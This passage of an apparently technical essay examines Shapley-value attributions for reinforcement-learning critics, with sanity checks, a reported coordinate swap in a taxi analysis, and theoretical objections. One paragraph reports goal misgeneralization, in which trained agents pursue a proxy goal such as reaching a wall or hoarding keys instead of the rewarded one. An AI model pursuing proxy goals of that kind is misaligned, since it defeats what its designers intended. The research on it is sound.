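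An agent that is still learning can temporarily have the same kind of gap. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) explains that a small step size makes a value estimate less sensitive to noisy observations but slower to respond to change. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate of 10 shrinks by a tenth each time the agent opens the door and gets nothing. After ten attempts it is still about 3.5, and the key's share of the error is about +1.7.

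Faster learning can't correct an outdated value if the agent never has the relevant experience. If no agent has arrived with the key since the door stopped giving a reward, the estimate stays at 10 at any step size. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes agents that learned to avoid something while their reward was distorted and kept avoiding it after the distortion stopped. The safe policy kept working, so they never had the experience that would have corrected them.

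*What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (2026) reports a similar effect in an agent that plays a card game. The agent took one card three out of four times it was offered. After an update made the card useless without a partner, the agent mostly stopped taking it. When the original rule was restored, the agent took 400 to 500 million decisions to regain about half its former preference for the card. The paper attributes this to the agent learning only from the options it tries.

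Comparing predicted and measured returns can also miss an outdated estimate if the agent avoids the action in question, because measured returns reflect only what the current policy does. For example, the agent at the junction may have learned to take the exit even with the key before the door starts giving a reward of 10 again. The critic predicts 2 and the agent collects 2, so there is no gap, even though the estimate for opening the door is badly out of date.

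Even a correct account of what the critic values may not describe what the agent pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on a platform game in which the only reward was a coin that always lay against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The critic's estimates did not discernibly differ between levels with and without the coin, and were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. This suggests that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

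The same paper has better evidence, from behaviour, of an agent pursuing keys. The agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded only for opening chests. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were of no use. The frozen agent at the junction never faces a choice like that, because it either has the key when it arrives or doesn't.

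## Checking an attribution before relying on it

Comparing a critic's attributions with those of measured returns helps only if both sets are correct. Five checks can expose the common mistakes, although a wrong attribution can pass several of them.

### Five checks

The first check is whether the attributions add up to the right total. For a prediction attribution, the sum should equal the critic's estimate for the state minus its average estimate over the reference states. For an outcome attribution, it should equal the return with every feature visible minus the return with none. A mismatch points to a missing coalition, the wrong baseline or a different quantity from the one the analyst intended. The four published taxi shares that summed to -5.9 failed this check. FastSVERL's networks always pass because a final correction forces the sum, so the total before the correction is more informative.

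The next check is to add a noise feature that carries no information, such as a coin flip for each visit. Its attribution should be about zero. This check exposes an analysis that averages over too few matching visits. Suppose the noise feature at the junction is a random number with many decimals. The number is different on each visit, so it identifies the visit and predicts the junction's value as well as the key does. With conditional fill-in, the key's +4 then becomes +2 for the key and +2 for the random number. The noise feature should therefore have about as many distinct values as the real features. Training a network to estimate coalition values doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Yeh and colleagues prove that such a network's loss on a finite log is lowest when it reproduces the averages over exact matches. With marginal fill-in, a feature that the critic never receives gets exactly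 zero, so the check mostly tests the code.

Beechey and Şimşek report a similar result for their 36-feature Mastermind game, where their network gave attributions of about zero to the guess slots the agent hadn't used. They take this as a sign that the approximation respects the nullity axiom. This is weak evidence, because an empty slot carries information about how far the game has progressed. In the two-letter version, the empty bottom row had large behaviour attributions on the first turn. Nobody knows whether the exact values for the unused slots are zero.

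The third check is to average each feature's prediction attributions over the visited states. The average should be zero because the observer's forecasts have the same average whatever the observer knows. Suppose the junction's attributions come from an old log in which half the visits had the key, but the agent now has it in only a tenth. The average is then $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.2$, which reveals the mismatch. The check also works for marginal fill-in if the analyst draws the missing features together from the same visits. Every coalition then has the same average value over those visits as its complement, and Shapley values depend only on differences between the two, so the attributions average to zero. Outcome attributions needn't average to zero, but the behaviour attributions of the averaged policy must, so an analyst can still check that stage.

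The next check is to repeat the calculation with a second fill-in rule and a second reference distribution, such as the later half of the log. The numbers will usually change, which isn't a fault in itself, but the conclusion should stay the same. "The charger matters more than the lamp" holds under marginal fill-in (4 and 1) but not under conditional fill-in (2.5 each), so anyone who states it needs to add that it concerns the critic's formula. A conclusion that holds under both rules can still be wrong, because changes to the critic in rarely visited states can distort the attributions under both.

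The last check is to run the whole procedure, including labels and plots, on a case small enough to solve exactly. The features should have different shares. In the dice state (1,1), both dice get -0.15, so the result would look the same if the code had swapped them. State 1 of the five-state gridworld is a better test because its outcome attributions are 4 for x and 2 for y.

| Fault | Checks it can pass | Checks that can expose it |
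|---|---|---|
| Every feature gets an equal share of the right total | Sum, zero average, second fill-in rule | Noise feature, exact small case |
| Two features have each other's values | Sum, noise feature, zero average, second fill-in rule | Exact small case |
| The log is old | Sum, noise feature, exact small case | Zero average, second reference distribution |
| Every visit in the log is unique | Sum, zero average, exact small case | Noise feature, second fill-in rule |
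| The critic is out of date | All five | Comparison with measured returns |

### A guess about Minesweeper

Correct attributions can still be hard to interpret. Beechey and colleagues (2023) found negative outcome attributions for two unopened Minesweeper squares that hid mines. The agent lost 20 points for opening a mine. The negative attributions meant that seeing these squares lowered the agent's expected return, which is odd because a player would expect more information about the board to help.

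They guessed that seeing that a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. This is plausible because, when the agent can't see a square, its policy is averaged over many positions, including some where the square is already open and can't be chosen. Once the agent sees that the square is unopened, those positions are excluded from the average. To test the guess, they divided the probability of opening each available square among the features. Each unopened square contributed positively to its own probability of being opened.

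The test could have failed, so its result supports the guess, but the guess doesn't fully explain the negative sign. One move earlier, seeing one of the mined squares also made the agent more likely to open it, yet that square's outcome attribution wasn't negative. Beechey and colleagues found that seeing the square raised the probability of the best move much more than it raised the probability of opening the square.

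A complete test is possible because each coalition's return in Minesweeper is a weighted average of action values, so by linearity

$$\phi_i^{\text{outcome}} = \sum_a \phi_i^{\text{behaviour}}(a)\,Q(s,a)$$

where the behaviour attributions use probabilities rescaled to the available moves. Suppose that seeing a mined square adds 0.02 to the probability of opening it, for a loss of 20. It also adds 0.04 to a safe move that costs nothing, and takes 0.06 from a square that hides the other mine half the time, for an expected loss of 10. The outcome attribution is $0.02 \times (-20) + 0.04 \times 0 - 0.06 \times (-10) = +0.2$, even though the agent is now more likely to hit the first mine.

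### A convincing story about the wrong numbers

The same 2023 paper analysed a taxi on its way to a waiting passenger and reported that the y-coordinate contributed much more to the return than the x-coordinate. According to the paper, an agent that sees x = 4 but not y might be in the passenger's square, so it sometimes tries a pick-up and loses 10 points if it is in the wrong place. An agent that also sees y avoids this risk.

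In 2025, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates' values. In the corrected version, x contributes more than y.

The explanation of the pick-up was partly right, as they acknowledge, but it covered too few of the terms in the Shapley sum. It included only the orders in which the agent learns y after x, which are half of the possible orders. It also left out what x contributes when the agent already knows y.

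A swap like this passes the first four checks, and the fifth can miss it too. The 2023 paper's local gridworld values had x and y the right way round, so an exact match there would have wrongly suggested that the taxi results were also correct. Comparison with an exact case can only reveal errors in results that use the same code and labels.

People can find a reason for almost any ranking once they have seen it. It is safer to write down the expected signs and order beforehand, or to give a colleague the values with two features swapped. If the colleague can explain the swapped values just as well, an explanation of the original values is no evidence that they are right. Beechey and colleagues also made their Minesweeper guess after seeing the result, but it implied something about a different set of numbers, which they could check.

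### Shapley values as measures of importance

Some criticisms apply even to error-free attributions. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the mathematics of sharing credit doesn't fit what people want from an explanation. In their view, there is no good choice among the fill-in rules, and they also raise objections that apply whichever rule the analyst chooses.

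One objection to conditional fill-in concerns redundant features. Suppose a second copy of the x-coordinate is added to the state in the five-state gridworld. The agent behaves as before, but in state 1, y's outcome attribution falls from 2 to 1.33, while the total for x and its copy rises from 4 to 4.67, or 2.33 each. This happens because the copy makes the value of x more likely to be available to the agent before the value of y. Prediction attributions have the same problem under conditional fill-in. The objection matters in practice because state descriptions often contain near-copies, such as a position and a distance to the goal.

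An analyst can treat the original feature and its copy as one player, which restores the attributions of 4 and 2, or use asymmetric Shapley values and place the copy after the original. The asymmetric result depends heavily on prior knowledge, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation. Grouping also requires judgement when two features overlap only partly.

Their objection to the linearity axiom, which they call additivity, applies under either fill-in rule. They argue that adding two games together has no natural meaning, and that the axiom gives uninformative results for models that aren't sums. For example, if a critic multiplies two independent features that each average zero, each feature always gets half of the output, even if one is 10 and the other 0.5. Outcome attributions can also be split equally like this when the agent gains nothing until it sees every feature.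 But the objection seems weaker for reinforcement learning, because rewards do add up, and the table that splits each feature's attribution by reward source depends on linearity.

The baseline may not correspond to anything that could happen. For example, the observer at the junction starts from a forecast of 6, although every visit is worth either 10 or 2. This problem affects prediction attributions more than outcome attributions, because the baseline for outcome attributions is at least an average return that an agent could get by acting without the information.

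A positive attribution also doesn't mean that a higher feature value would be better. Suppose the output is $2 - (x-1)^2$ and $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. At $x = 1$ the attribution is +2, but the output is already at its maximum, so any change to $x$ lowers it. Outcome attributions don't support this inference either, because they measure the effect of seeing a feature, not of changing it.

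### Inferring a model's behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) formally proves that last objection for methods that are complete and linear. A complete method satisfies the efficiency axiom, with the model's average output as the baseline. A method is linear, in the paper's sense, if each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature.

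Suppose a critic is such a sum, and its battery term is worth 10 at the current charge of 50% and 6 on average. The two conditions then fix the battery's attribution at +4. The term could be rising or falling at 50%, because its values at other charge levels can still bring the average to 6. The attribution is +4 in both cases, so an engineer can't use it to determine whether a little more charge would raise the critic's estimate.

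Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rising" with probability $p$ is right about rising critics with probability $p$ and about falling ones with probability $1-p$, so the two probabilities always sum to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a higher sum. In experiments on eight standard datasets, they also found failures on average, not just in the worst case.

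The theorem applies directly to prediction attributions with marginal fill-in if the critic is a neural network with continuous inputs. Conditional fill-in isn't linear in this sense when features are correlated, since it attributes 2.5 to the lamp for a critic that ignores the lamp. But the example works under both rules if the battery's charge is independent of the other features. The theorem doesn't apply to the key at the junction, because the key has only two possible values. If the key is present in half of all visits, an attribution of +4 implies that the critic's values with and without it differ by exactly 8.

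The theorem doesn't cover outcome attributions, because their baseline is the return of a less informed agent, not the average of a model's output. But the engineer still can't learn from them what the agent would do at 55% charge. If neither the agent's normal behaviour nor its mistakes ever lead to 55% charge, its policy there doesn't affect the attributions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then evaluating the model many times to answer it. This is easy with a critic, since one can enter 55% and read the estimate, although the critic may never have trained on such a state. The +4 can still be correct as a statement about an observer's forecast, but it can't be used to infer the feature's effect, as Shapley values commonly are. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility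 criterion had no effect on the results.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful to each trained model, stable across models and complete, in the sense of deciding every pair. A computer has checked the proof. Suppose one training run gives the charger and the lamp weights of 8 and 2, and another gives 2 and 8. A faithful ranking changes between runs, a stable one is wrong about one of the critics, and a tie leaves the order undecided. Marginal prediction attributions change with the run, while conditional ones give a tie. Outcome attributions depend on the policy rather than the critic's weights, but they can also change if retraining produces a different policy. It is therefore worth retraining the agent a few times, if practical, before saying that one of two correlated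 features matters more.

### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva define relevance logically. A feature is relevant if its value belongs to at least one irreducible explanation, which is a set of feature values that fixes the output but would no longer do so if any value were removed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and zero to relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes/no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can get more credit than a relevant one.

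A small critic shows how this can happen. A robot is docked or undocked, in rain or in dry weather, and all four combinations are equally common. The critic's estimate is 3 whenever the robot is docked, 12 if it is undocked and dry, and 0 if it is undocked in the rain. In the state "docked, raining", being docked is enough to fix the estimate at 3, so the rain is irrelevant. The observer's forecast is 4.5 knowing nothing, 3 knowing that the robot is docked and 1.5 knowing that it is raining. Hence

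$$\phi_{\text{docked}} = \tfrac12[(3-4.5)+(3-1.5)] = 0, \qquad \phi_{\text{rain}} = \tfrac12[(1.5-4.5)+(3-3)] = -1.5$$

A Shapley attribution can give all the credit to an irrelevant feature. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because the calculation includes coalitions it should leave out, and concludes that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed".

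That conclusion seems too strong. An observer who learned about the rain first would lower the forecast by 3, while one who already knew that the robot was docked would not change it on learning about the rain. The -1.5 is the correct average of the two. It measures the effect of information on the forecast, whereas relevance concerns what is enough to guarantee the output. The practical warning still holds, though, because many readers would take the zero to mean that docking has nothing to do with the estimate.

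Outcome attributions can also assign nonzero values to irrelevant features. In state 2 of the five-state gridworld, the x-coordinate alone is enough to determine that the agent goes north, and the y-coordinate alone is not, so y is irrelevant to the action. But y still has an outcome attribution of -1/6.

### Evidence from exact answers and from users

In reinforcement learning, tests against known answers have mostly checked how accurately the Shapley values are calculated. Beechey and Şimşek, for example, compared their networks' output with exact Shapley values in small environments, but had no exact values for their larger games.

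Besides comparing an attribution with exact Shapley values, one can test it on an agent whose use of each feature is known in advance, like the self-driving car that follows the arrow and ignores the distance. With conditional fill-in, even a perfect approximation of the Shapley values would give the arrow and the distance equal credit, misleading a reader who wanted to know which feature the car uses.

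Beechey and colleagues (2025) call for studies based on real use cases, and Beechey and Şimşek describe formal user studies and practical deployment as essential. Neither paper includes a user study. The examples in both papers show that researchers who know the method and the game can make sense of the attributions, but the taxi example shows that they can also make sense of wrong ones.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested two related kinds of explanation, saliency maps and reward bars, on 124 people who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. The result may not apply to Shapley values, which the study didn't test.

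The studies that Kumar and colleagues cite from outside reinforcement learning are discouraging. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Weerts and colleagues (2019) found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. Passi and Jackson (2018) watched managers at a company call a model useful because its most important features matched their intuitions. When other features didn't match, a data scientist told them that models use complex mathematics to find things people may not know.

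The taxi mistake suggests a direct test for reinforcement learning. Researchers could show one group of participants the correct attributions, a second group the swapped ones, and a third group none, then ask everyone how much return the agent would lose without each coordinate. They could run the agent to get the right answers, and compare the first and third groups to see whether correct attributions help at all.
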